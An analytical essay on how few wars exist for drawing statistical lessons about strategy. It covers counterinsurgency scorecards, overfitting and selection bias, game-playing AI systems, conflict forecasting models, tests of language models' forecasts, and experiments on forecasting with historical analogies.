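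The 2013 scorecard also used different factors. The researchers dropped nine of the 27 original factors, including democracy, air dominance and the resettlement of civilians. They added eight, such as unity of command and whether a foreign army was fighting for the rebels. They also lowered the standard for government legitimacy. So the second perfect result does not confirm the first scorecard. Applying the 2010 list, unchanged, to the new wars would have been a much stronger test.

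In the larger study, every winning government reduced the rebels' tangible support, showed that it and its forces were committed to winning, and adapted. No losing government did all three. Reducing tangible support no longer explained every result by itself, because two governments in the larger set did so and still lost. But it mattered more than popularity. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the rebels' supplies while most people in the area still favoured the rebels, and lost all three in which they had the people's support but left the supplies largely intact.

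### How chance can produce a good fit

Overfitting can easily produce a scorecard that sorts past wars well even if its factors have nothing to do with winning, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a researcher studies 30 wars, of which the government won 15 and lost 15, and answers 76 yes-or-no questions about each war by tossing a coin. If "yes" matches a win and "no" matches a loss, the answers to each question will match the outcome in 15 wars on average. By luck, the answers to about 27 of the 76 questions will match the outcome in at least 18 wars or in at most 12.

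The researcher keeps those 27 factors, calls the ones that match wins "good" and the ones that match losses "bad", and discards the other 49. With the bad factors reversed, each of the 27 matches the outcome in about 19 of the 30 wars, or 63%. In a typical war, about 17 of the 27 factors (27 × 0.63) therefore point to the right result, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A majority needs only 14, so a scorecard that follows the majority will classify about 28 of the 30 wars correctly, or a little over nine in ten. On 30 new wars it would get about 15 right, because the factors are coin tosses.

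The calculation shows a risk in the method but doesn't refute the real scorecards. RAND took its factors from existing theories of counterinsurgency, so it had reasons to expect them to matter before it looked at the results. Its perfect split between wins and losses is also better than luck would usually produce. In the 2010 data, the average score is nearly fifteen points higher in wins than in losses, compared with about seven points in the coin-toss version.

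But the researchers let the outcomes influence the scorecard. They used patterns in the data as well as the theories to decide which factors were good or bad, and they set the thresholds by looking at who had won. For example, they counted a government as communicating well if it met two of the seven standards, because that cut-off included all eight wins and only two losses. They acknowledged that this showed each approach in its best light, and checked the result by raising the thresholds for seven of the twelve approaches. Every winner still followed at least four approaches, and no loser followed more than two.

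I therefore think overlap between the factors and the outcome is a more likely explanation for the perfect split than luck. Several good factors, such as expanding secure areas and making people feel safe, are partly descriptions of winning. The researchers declined to test amnesties because governments often offer them when a war is nearly over, which made it hard to tell whether the amnesty or the success came first. The same doubt applies to secure areas. The researchers answered that theory gives good reasons to think these practices help cause victory. That is fair, but it means the evidence for causation comes more from the theory than from the scorecard.

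### Objections from other scholars

Joshua Rovner and Tim Hoyt of the US Naval War College objected to the idea of a checklist. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *There's no checklist for counterinsurgency* (2010), they argued that building a state usually involves a ruthless struggle for power, and that ending that struggle usually requires some of the "bad practices". An outside power that insisted on good behaviour could then prolong the war without settling who rules.

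One of their examples was Sri Lanka, which destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. A later field study of that war for the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly found that brute force against an insurgency's leaders can bring a decisive victory under some conditions. Sri Lanka was not among the original 30 wars because its insurgency began too early.

Christopher Paul replied, "Our report isn't perfect; little in social science is", and complained that the critics had exploited the report's openness about its limits while ignoring its strengths. John Fishel, who had published a similar study with Max Manwaring, also defended the research in a comment, arguing that a few exceptions call for more research but don't overturn a pattern across many wars. Five of the 43 cases in their study had not fitted its model.

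The larger study included Sri Lanka and gives Rovner and Hoyt some support. Of the 33 governments that used both collective punishment and escalating repression, 10 won, compared with 18 of the 26 that did not use both. So repression often fails, but governments can win while using it. These rates can't show how much repression contributed to the defeats, since governments may turn to it when they are already losing.

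Hazelton (2021) makes a more damaging argument in *Bullets Not Ballots*, that governments won wars such as those in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines (the Huk rebellion) and Oman (Dhofar) by using force against civilians and making deals with rival elites. People often cite these four wars, all of which are in the 2013 study, as proof that good government defeats rebellions. Hazelton's explanation and the scorecard's finding that winners had more good practices could both be true, because the researchers recorded which practices were present but could not measure how much each one contributed.

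### Afghanistan

In early 2011, while the war in Afghanistan was still going on, RAND asked eleven experts on the country to use the scorecard to rate the campaign against the Taliban. They made worst-case judgements, so a good factor counted only if it was present across most of the contested area, while a bad one counted if it was more than an isolated problem. A factor got half a point if fewer than 70% of the experts agreed.

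*Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise with the revised list, and *COIN Scorecard Update* (Paul and Clarke, 2016) reported a third round from 2015.

| Year | Good | Bad | Afghanistan's score | Highest past loss | Lowest past win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 4.5 | +3.5 | 0 | +5 |
| 2013 | 8 | 6 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 2015 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2 | −1 | +2 |

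In 2011, Afghanistan's score was higher than those of past losses and lower than those of past wins. Its 2013 score was lower but tied with the lowest-scoring past wins, because both the list of factors and the set of wars had changed. Paul and colleagues took this as a sign of overall improvement. They also worried that Afghanistan had more bad factors than any past winner, and that the Afghan government might not keep up the good practices after foreign troops left.

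In August 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and the government collapsed, so a forecast of victory based on the +2 would have been wrong. The researchers had warned in both later reports that a perfect fit to past wars did not guarantee correct predictions. In 2015 they thought Afghan forces could hold the Taliban to a stalemate and that a negotiated settlement was the most promising way to end the war.

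Their other findings pointed more clearly towards defeat. In the 30 original wars, cutting the rebels' tangible support had separated wins from losses as perfectly as the full scorecard did, and the 2011 panel found that the Afghan campaign had not cut it. In 2013 and 2015 the experts found that Afghanistan still lacked this factor and also lacked sufficient commitment, so it was missing two of the three things that every past winner had. Rules that fit the old wars equally well gave different answers about the new one. This is the practical danger of having many factors and few cases, and it remains even when the fit is perfect.

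Even so, the fall of Kabul is a weak test of the scorecard. It is only one war, and the last of these scores was six years old by then. The scorecard also applies to the decisive phase, which people can usually identify only once a war is over. If experts had scored Afghanistan in the summer of 2021, as its army was dissolving, the total would probably have been negative and the scorecard would have seemed right. A proper test would need scores for many current insurgencies, published in advance, with a fixed date for checking them. It would take years, because past winners needed a median of almost six more years to win after first reaching a score of +2.

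Nagl and Yingling, writing in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, blame the collapse on the Trump administration's deal with the Taliban and the Biden administration's withdrawal. They argue that the United States could have sustained its support for much longer. If they are right, the result depended heavily on a political decision in Washington. The 2013 list counts economic dependence on foreign supporters as a bad factor, but subtracts one point for it, as for every other bad factor. Equal weights make a scorecard easy to use but can hide a single weakness that is enough to lose the war.

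### When the weaker side wins

Arreguin-Toft's study of asymmetric wars, the source of the ten-to-one definition of a strong side, addressed a narrower question using many more cases, 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. The strong side won about 71% of them, but the weak side's share of victories rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

Arreguin-Toft thought the result depended on whether the two sides' strategies matched. Each side could fight directly, with regular forces aimed at the enemy's forces, or indirectly. The indirect approach was guerrilla war for the weak side and, for the strong side, what he called barbarism, which mostly meant deliberate violence against civilians. He predicted that the strong side would usually win when both chose the same approach, because nothing would then offset its advantage in power. When the approaches differed,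 as when a regular army chases guerrillas, the war would drag on and the strong side might lose patience. The data fit his predictions, with strong sides winning 76% of the wars with matching approaches and weak sides winning 63% of those with opposite approaches.

If all these percentages describe the same set of wars, only about 25 of the 197 had opposite approaches. That is a small group, but the difference between the weak side's success rates, 63% and 24%, is too large to attribute to chance.

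The coding of strategies is a bigger problem. Arreguin-Toft gave each side a single label in most wars, but strategies change during long wars, and in Vietnam the Americans fought guerrillas and regular North Vietnamese units at the same time. The label may also depend partly on the result. A weak army that fights in the open against an enemy ten times as strong will often lose within weeks, and the war is then coded as one with matching approaches. If the army survives long enough to turn to guerrilla war, a researcher may label the whole war by its longer guerrilla phase. Some of the apparent advantage of guerrilla war could therefore arise because only armies that survived the early fighting went on to wage one.

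The insurgency studies seem to contradict Arreguin-Toft on guerrilla war, but the results are compatible because the sets of wars differ. In RAND's 59 wars, no government won unless it was strong enough to force the rebels to fight as guerrillas, so the scorecard counts guerrilla war as a good sign for the government. Arreguin-Toft included only wars with a very strong side, against which open battle is usually hopeless. Many governments in the insurgency studies were weak enough for rebels to beat in open battle, so those rebels had no need to fight as guerrillas.

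## How many cases does pattern-finding need, and how many are there?

The larger of the two RAND scorecards covered 59 wars, and Arreguin-Toft's study of asymmetric wars covered 197. Whether that is enough depends on how large a difference a researcher is trying to detect. If one strategy wins 90% of the time and another wins half the time, about three dozen wars can be enough to show it. Most claims about strategy involve smaller differences, and there have been too few wars between states since 1816 to test them.

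### How many wars there are

Most statistical work on wars between states starts from one list, maintained by an academic project called Correlates of War. Its *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) covers wars up to 2007 and includes 95 interstate wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The earliest began in 1823 and the latest in 2003, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine is not included.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) counts only 38 interstate wars since 1946. A planner comparing two strategies for a weaker state that starts a war in the nuclear age has far fewer cases to work with.

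| Wars between states | Number |
|---|---|
| All, 1816–2007 | 95 |
| Since 1946 | 38 |
| Since 1946, with a weaker initiator | about 14 |
| The same, for each of two strategies | about 7 |

The last two rows are estimates. The initiator was the weaker side in 30 of Lindley and Schildkraut's 79 wars, or 38%, and 38% of 38 is about 14. The final row assumes an even split, because the standard list doesn't record strategy. Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* describes a dataset, still under construction, that adds military strategy and war aims to the project's civil wars.

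The list also contains mistakes. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked it against the project's own rules and found more than 30% of the 95 wars needed a correction to the outcome, initiator, participants or classification as a war. The total also depends on which states count as independent. Gleditsch (2004), in *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, added wars after revising the list of independent states.

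Researchers can get more cases by dividing wars into smaller parts. Correlates of War offers a version of its data that splits each war into pairs of opponents. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, discusses a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991. But parts of the same war share many of the same causes. Germany beat the Netherlands and Belgium in the same month of 1940, with the same army and the same plan, so counting two victories does not double the evidence for the plan.

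Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared each year of a war with the next to study how much the fighting grows or shrinks. They had 1,415 of these comparisons from 188 civil wars, but only 97 from 18 interstate wars. They found no sign that the two kinds of war escalate differently, though with so few interstate wars they could have missed a fairly large difference. In 44% of the civil-war comparisons, the death toll was exactly the same in both years. The researchers think this is probably an artefact of their database, which often divides a war's total deaths evenly among its years.

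### Have large wars become rarer?

The record is too short even for some questions that don't involve strategy, such as whether something about the world changed after 1945 that made large wars less frequent. Large wars here are the top quarter of the list, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, and five between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen years. Many people have concluded from this drop that something did change.

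In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, to see how often a peace as long as the one since 1940 would occur. Each simulation kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so such a peace is ordinary even when the risk of war is constant.

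The 62% figure includes quiet stretches anywhere in the simulated history, which is the right test for people who noticed the peace first and explained it afterwards. For someone who predicted in 1945 that large wars would become rarer, the right test is easier because it covers only the years after the prediction. If 24 large wars fell at random over the 181 years, five or fewer would land in the last 64 about 10% of the time. That is better evidence of a change, but it still falls short of the usual 5% standard.

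Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the present pattern would have to last about 100 more years before it became convincing evidence of change. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The wait is long partly because wars vary so much in size that a long run of small ones is weak evidence of when the next huge one will come. The median interstate war killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million.

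In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimated that it would take 100 to 140 years to detect a change in the pattern of war, but added that data on where wars happened, who fought and why could shorten the wait. Other researchers think they have already found a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that place it around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. Clauset's result is consistent with a modest change at one of these dates, but not a dramatic one. The spread of dates suggests that the answer depends heavily on which wars and methods researchers choose.

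### How many wars it takes to compare two strategies

Suppose strategy A wins 70% of the time and strategy B wins 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. If they observe n wars for each strategy, luck makes the measured gap vary with a standard deviation of

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = √(0.46 / n).

They announce a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For a true gap of 0.20 to pass that threshold four times in five, it has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, which makes 2.8 in all. Setting 0.20 equal to 2.8 × √(0.46 / n) gives

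n = 0.46 × (2.8 / 0.20)² ≈ 90.

The comparison therefore needs about 180 wars, nearly twice as many as the list contains. Half would have to be clear examples of one strategy, and half clear examples of the other. The same formula gives the number of wars needed for other gaps.

| True success rates | Wars per strategy | Wars in all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 34 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 72 |
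| 70% and 50% | 90 | 180 |
| 60% and 50% | 384 | 768 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many wars. Lindley and Schildkraut measured a gap of eight points between stronger and weaker initiators. Confirming a gap that small would take about 600 wars started by the stronger side and 600 started by the weaker. New interstate wars have begun every 1.91 years on average, so that many would take more than 2,000 years to accumulate.

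Mistakes in the data increase the number of wars needed. If researchers recorded 15% of the outcomes wrongly at random, a true gap of 20 points would look like a gap of 14, and the number of wars needed per strategy would rise from 90 to about 190.

Military writers often argue from far smaller samples. Suppose strategy A won 7 wars out of 10 and strategy B won 4 out of 10. If the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. The 95% range for the true difference in win rates runs from 12 percentage points in favour of B to 72 in favour of A.

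A general who had to choose between them and knew nothing else should still choose A. Someone who initially thought every success rate equally likely would now put the probability that A is better at about 90%. A record like this can break a tie, but it shouldn't outweigh a good reason to think the present war is different.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the probability of failure in each case is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 20 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be around 15%. In RAND's first study, governments won all eight cases in which they cut the rebels' support, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%. RAND's larger study found two failures.

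The same rule applies to events that have not happened for a long time. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the annual risk has been constant, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3.7%, and at that rate the chance of at least one use in the next fifty years would be 85%. A risk of one in ten thousand a year is also consistent with the record. A government can therefore use the record to rule out very high annual risks, but not to determine whether the remaining danger is negligible or severe.

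### How choice distorts the record

These calculations assume that the choice of strategy was unrelated to the chance of winning the attacker already had. That is rarely true, and the resulting selection bias can make a useless strategy look good. Imagine 100 wars in which surprise attack makes no difference to the result. In 50 of them the target has no allies and the attacker wins 70% of the time, while in the other 50 it has allies and the attacker wins 30% of the time. Leaders prefer to try surprise when the target has no allies, so surprise attacks tend to succeed more often than other attacks even though surprise doesn't help.

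| | Target alone | Target with allies | Attacker's wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | 40 wars | 10 wars | 28 + 3 = 31 | 62% |
| No surprise | 10 wars | 40 wars | 7 + 12 = 19 | 38% |

Surprise appears to add 24 points but has no effect. Even with data on 10,000 wars, the gap would still be 24 points, and researchers would only be more confident in it. They can remove the bias by comparing attacks with and without surprise only among wars in which the target fought alone, but only if someone recorded the target's allies. Each such comparison also shrinks the sample. Leaders also act on many things that no database contains, such as a spy's report or a low opinion of the enemy's general.

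The bias can also make a sound strategy look bad, since leaders who are losing tend to gamble. Germany's surprise offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 failed, but Germany was close to defeat whatever it tried. A similar problem affects one of the best-known findings about strategy, that major nonviolent campaigns achieve their goals more than twice as often as violent ones (Chenoweth and Stephan, cited in Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari 2022, *When the Levee Breaks*). Detecting a gap that wide doesn't take hundreds of cases. But some movements take up arms because the government has already crushed peaceful protest, and those movements would probably have had poor odds with either method.

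Leaving out avoided wars can mislead just as badly. Suppose 20 threatened states arm themselves heavily, and their enemies leave 16 of them alone. The other four face enemies determined enough to attack anyway, and three of them lose. A list of wars would show heavily armed states losing three times out of four, although 17 of the 20 escaped defeat. A list of all threatened states would correct this, but it is much harder to compile, because a government that decides not to attack may leave no record of having considered it.

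Companies face the same problem, but they can run randomized experiments, whereas governments cannot assign wars at random. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, gives the example of a delivery company where customers with discount coupons buy more. Many of them would have ordered anyway, so the correlation exaggerates the coupons' effect. The company can measure that effect by sending coupons to randomly chosen customers and comparing their purchases with those of the other customers.

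### What game-playing systems had that strategists lack

The machine-learning systems that mastered games of strategy in the 2010s and early 2020s learned from far more examples than any student of war has. The three best-known systems first learned from games played by people.

| System | Game | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) | Go | about 160,000 |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2019) | StarCraft II, a video game of war and economics | about 971,000 |
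| Cicero (Meta, 2022) | Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal | about 125,000 |

AlphaStar's engineers had roughly 10,000 games for every interstate war on the list. The games also had identical rules, complete records and undisputed winners.

Even 160,000 games were not enough to train the AlphaGo network that estimated who was winning from a board position. The games contained about 30 million positions, but successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. The network memorised the results of particular games and did much worse on new ones. DeepMind solved this problem by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. Scorecards of past wars risk the same overfitting. Researchers who split one war into many battles or months face the same problem, but they can't solve it by generating millions of separate wars.

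Self-play worked because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, working out the position after each move and the winner at the end. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. To use self-play for war, someone would have to write the rules, including how far a tired battalion will advance and whether an ally will keep its promise. A system that practised under those rules would learn to win in the simulation, including by exploiting any mistakes in it.

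Cicero's designers faced part of this difficulty even in the board game Diplomacy. Its rules are simple and fully known, but a player wins by getting other people to cooperate, and the rules don't specify how people respond to an offer or a betrayal. Programs that learned Diplomacy only from self-play tended to develop habits that human players didn't share, so Meta kept Cicero's play close to what it had learned from about 125,000 human games. Alliances and threats between states also depend on human reactions, but there is no archive of crises that large to learn from.

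Military planners have begun to use simulators anyway. Gallitelli, an Italian army officer, examined COA-GPT, an experimental system at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a language model proposes battle plans within seconds and a simulation scores them. A plan gains 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground, and loses 10 when a friendly unit dies or retreats. Gallitelli objects that the simulation assumes perfect knowledge of where every unit is and leaves out the enemy's will to fight. Plans that score well in the simulation could therefore fail in a real battle. His warning about the scores is sound, but staff officers can still use the system to generate options and then judge those options themselves.

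*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI has succeeded mostly in commerce, where data are plentiful and there are many chances to train, while war is rare and its records are confused. It cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work, partly because the enemy could change its weapons and decoys when it attacked.

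### Forecasting where violence will happen

Conflict forecasting is the one part of the field with millions of data points. Researchers divide the world into countries or small squares and predict how many people fighting will kill in each one in a given month. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) tuned their models on about 4.4 million square-months from Africa and the Middle East, with squares about 55 kilometres across near the equator. Fewer than 0.4% of these square-months, at most about 17,500, had any recorded deaths, and many of those were from the same few wars.

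Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths, so a forecast of peace is usually right but gives no warning of war. In an earlier contest run by VIEWS, a leading conflict early-warning system, most entries did worse than a forecast that nothing would change. The models were particularly poor at anticipating new wars in peaceful places, where a warning would be most valuable.

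The next contest asked 13 teams to forecast a range of possible death tolls, with probabilities, for months that had not yet happened, from July 2024 to June 2025. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that in February 2025 the organisers' own benchmark led the rankings for both countries and squares. This benchmark, Conflictology, relies on the recent history of violence in each place. Mittermaier and colleagues' models were among those closest behind it for squares. In tests on 2018–2023, their models had beaten benchmarks of this kind, most clearly in countries that had some violence. The early live results suggest that this advantage is small, though they don't overturn the earlier finding.

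Much of what these systems learn is that violence continues where it has recently occurred. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only the past pattern of violence in space and time, yet it beat the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used data on protests and geography, for all three types of violence compared. Mittermaier and colleagues note that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when fighting will break out. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another method against VIEWS, looks only six months ahead, on the grounds that a year is probably too far for this kind of prediction.

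High accuracy on such tasks therefore doesn't require much knowledge of strategy. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's best model ranked a random country-year with armed conflict as riskier than a random one without it almost 98% of the time. An aid agency can use these rankings to decide where to store food, but a general or a mediator wants to know whether an offensive or a ceasefire offer would reduce the deaths, which the model was not built to predict. *Can AI Do Strategy?* treats these two kinds of prediction as different levels of reasoning. Predicting what will happen if present trends continue requires only correlations, whereas predicting the effect of an action requires knowledge of causes.

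General-purpose language models have not always done better at this kind of forecasting. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths in 22 countries would rise by more than 30% over the next month. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence. GPT-4o predicted no rises in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage by the same measure, and missed all five that occurred, including Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used eleven facts about recent violence, but not which country they came from, did better overall than either language model.

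The first comparison was harsh on the language models, which received only a country's name and a date and could do little except judge by the country's reputation. Nemkova then gave them the number of violent events in the previous three months, and their overall scores fell. This drop is more worrying than the first result, although event counts are less informative than the eleven facts, which included deaths and whether they were increasing. The result is good evidence about how those two models handled such numbers, but weak evidence about the much stronger models available by late 2026, which Nemkova did not test.

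### Induction, abduction and language models

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that the main problem is the kind of reasoning machine learning uses, rather than the shortage of wars. They say machine learning works by induction, inferring a general rule from many examples, whereas command in war calls for abduction, inferring the explanation that best accounts for a particular and often puzzling set of facts. They think neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction, so AI will remain of limited use for both tactical and strategic command.

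An episode before Pearl Harbor shows the difference between induction and abduction. In late November 1941, American naval intelligence stopped hearing radio traffic from Japan's aircraft carriers. The carriers had gone quiet earlier that year while they stayed in home waters, so analysts assumed they were at home again. This was reasonable induction from a very small sample. An analyst reasoning by abduction would have listed at least two possible explanations for the silence: ships in port, or a fleet at sea under orders not to transmit. That would have given the navy a reason to search, though it would not have shown which explanation was true.

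Hunter and Bowen's distinction explains why a forecasting model that has learned from monthly death counts can't plan a campaign. It is less convincing as a permanent limit on AI. How a system learns doesn't determine what kinds of reasoning it can do afterwards, and people also learn to explain things from experience. Language models learn from tables of outcomes, but also from histories, memoirs and staff studies, which describe what commanders believed, which options they rejected and how historians later explained the result. These texts contain a great many examples of abductive reasoning about war, and a model trained on them can list explanations for a silent fleet.

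*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested leading language models on a war too recent to be in their training data, the conflict that began in early 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. At each of eleven moments in the conflict, Li, Li and Zhou gave the models only the news published up to that point and asked them what was happening and what might follow. The models often went beyond official statements and considered the military resources already committed, the need to deter further attacks and supply limits. Some anticipated escalation before the fighting began. They reasoned more reliably about energy and logistics than about leadership struggles and signals among many governments.

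Looking behind a government's words for the pressures that explain its actions is very close to what Hunter and Bowen mean by abduction, so the study by Li and colleagues is evidence against the claim that machine learning can't do abduction. It doesn't show that the models would choose good strategies, because they were asked to analyse events, not to direct a side. The 42 questions with checkable answers also all cover roughly one week of one war, so they are far from independent tests.

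Business strategists can try many more ideas, and *Can AI Do Strategy?* cites evidence that current models' proposals rival those of experienced professionals, especially for new companies. These comparisons mostly measure how good a proposal looks before anyone has tried it. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article by McBride in the same special issue, argues that language models are more likely to produce ideas that appear often in their training text. On this view, they are excellent at stating conventional wisdom but can't produce breakthroughs in science or strategy.

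AI systems settled several long-standing problems in mathematics during 2026, so the claim about science no longer holds. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof, and a system can practise until its proofs pass. The only such check on a strategy is the outcome of the conflict, which also depends on luck and the enemy. This fits the prediction in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that organisations will hand over strategic work to AI first where they can measure performance, even if other tasks demand deeper reasoning.

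Language models face the same shortage of cases. The histories in their training data cover the same 95 interstate wars, have the same gaps where leaders chose not to fight, and often give explanations fitted to a known result. Researchers can't fairly test a model on those wars because its training data includes the outcomes, so they have to wait for new ones. Showing that a model picks the better of two strategies 70% of the time, rather than 50%, would take about 47 new wars if each provided one clear test, or about 90 years at the historical rate. Civil wars and smaller crises would provide tests much sooner, but researchers would then have to show that skill at judging them carries over to wars between states.

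## Do analogies make forecasts of conflicts more accurate?

Khong showed that analogies probably shaped American decisions on Vietnam, but not whether they help people foresee what will happen. Researchers can test this without waiting for new wars by describing a real conflict to people who don't know how it ended, asking some of them to think of similar cases, and comparing everyone's forecasts with the outcome. The few experiments of this kind suggest that analogies help when someone can think of at least two, that a single analogy adds little, and that acting out the conflict works better than either.

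### How people pick an analogy

Trivial details can prompt the first analogy that comes to mind, which is one reason to distrust it. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. Their advice changed depending on whether irrelevant details in the description recalled Munich or Vietnam. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. Coaches judge players for a living, so expertise evidently did little to prevent the effect.

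Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, cite many laboratory experiments in which superficial likeness strongly affected which past case people remembered. Once people had a case in mind, they compared it with the present more sensibly and paid more attention to causes. Spellman and Holyoak found some evidence of such sensible comparison in the first two days of the Gulf War, in January 1991, when they asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was like Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of President Bush and the countries involved. Only 42 gave answers complete enough to analyse, but 34 of those matched Bush and the United States with a leader and that leader's own country. Twenty-one chose Roosevelt and wartime America, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain.

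A consistent analogy can still be ambiguous. Britain went to war when Germany invaded Poland, while the United States stayed out until Japan bombed it, so an analogy to World War II could support different advice about when to fight, depending on which country is the model.

Leaders also have a reason to use analogies apart from prediction, because analogies can help them persuade the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points.

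### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, suspected that people usually look for an analogy that supports what they already expect, and then stop. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes this harder:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the conflict and, where possible, a list of outcomes.
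2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

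Neustadt and May also told officials to list similarities and differences, but let them draw their own conclusions. Green and Armstrong did not leave that step to the experts, because they thought experts have useful knowledge but are unreliable at combining it.

A completed questionnaire shows how the procedure works and how it can fail. In 2001 the American telephone company Alltel tried to buy a smaller company, CenturyTel, which had offered to sell only its mobile business. One expert with more than 20 years' experience in conflict management thought of three analogies and rated their similarity to this conflict: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome in which Alltel bought all of CenturyTel at about the price it had offered, so that became the forecast. But Alltel bought only the mobile business,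 the outcome matched by the merger of facilities, which the expert had rated least similar.

### The results for eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts. They disguised the details where they thought it necessary, and discarded eight responses from experts who recognised the conflict anyway. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes. Someone choosing at random would be right 17% of the time with six options, 33% with three, and 28% on average across the eight conflicts.

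| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| American football players' pay, 1982 | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Dutch artists' sit-in at a museum, 1960s | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain, 1961 | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Alltel's bid for CenturyTel, 2001 | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Employee's grievance over the grading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
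| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Nurses' pay in New Zealand, 2000 | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The averages come from 97 forecasts with structured analogies and 106 from unaided judgement, but many of these concern the same conflict, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 200. If analogies made no difference, each of the eight gaps in accuracy would be equally likely to favour either method. Of the 256 ways to assign the gaps, 11 give structured analogies an average lead at least as large as the real one, a probability of about 4%. Including leads at least as large for unaided judgement raises the probability to about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

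The gain was largest for the dispute between Iraq and Syria, but that gain is also the hardest to interpret. All eight "unaided" forecasts of that dispute came from experts whom Green and Armstrong had asked for analogies but who couldn't think of any. The experts who did know of similar disputes may have forecast better because they knew more about the subject, rather than because they used analogies. The comparison for the CenturyTel bid has the same problem.

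In the other six conflicts, some experts made forecasts without being asked for analogies. A fairer test compares them with everyone who was asked, including those who thought of none. On that basis, Green and Armstrong's figures show that about 43% of forecasts were accurate when experts were asked for analogies, and 32% when they weren't. This advantage of about 11 points is a little smaller than the published one. Some doubt remains because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random.

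### One analogy or several

The number of analogies seems to matter more than having one at all. Experts who could think of none were right 34% of the time, those with one 38%, and those with two or more 56%. This counts against the way leaders often use history, since an adviser who cites Munich, or an admiral who remembers Port Arthur, usually has a single case in mind.

Forecasts were also more accurate when the expert's closest analogy came from their own life or that of someone close to them (49%) than when it came from other accounts (37%). Experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest.

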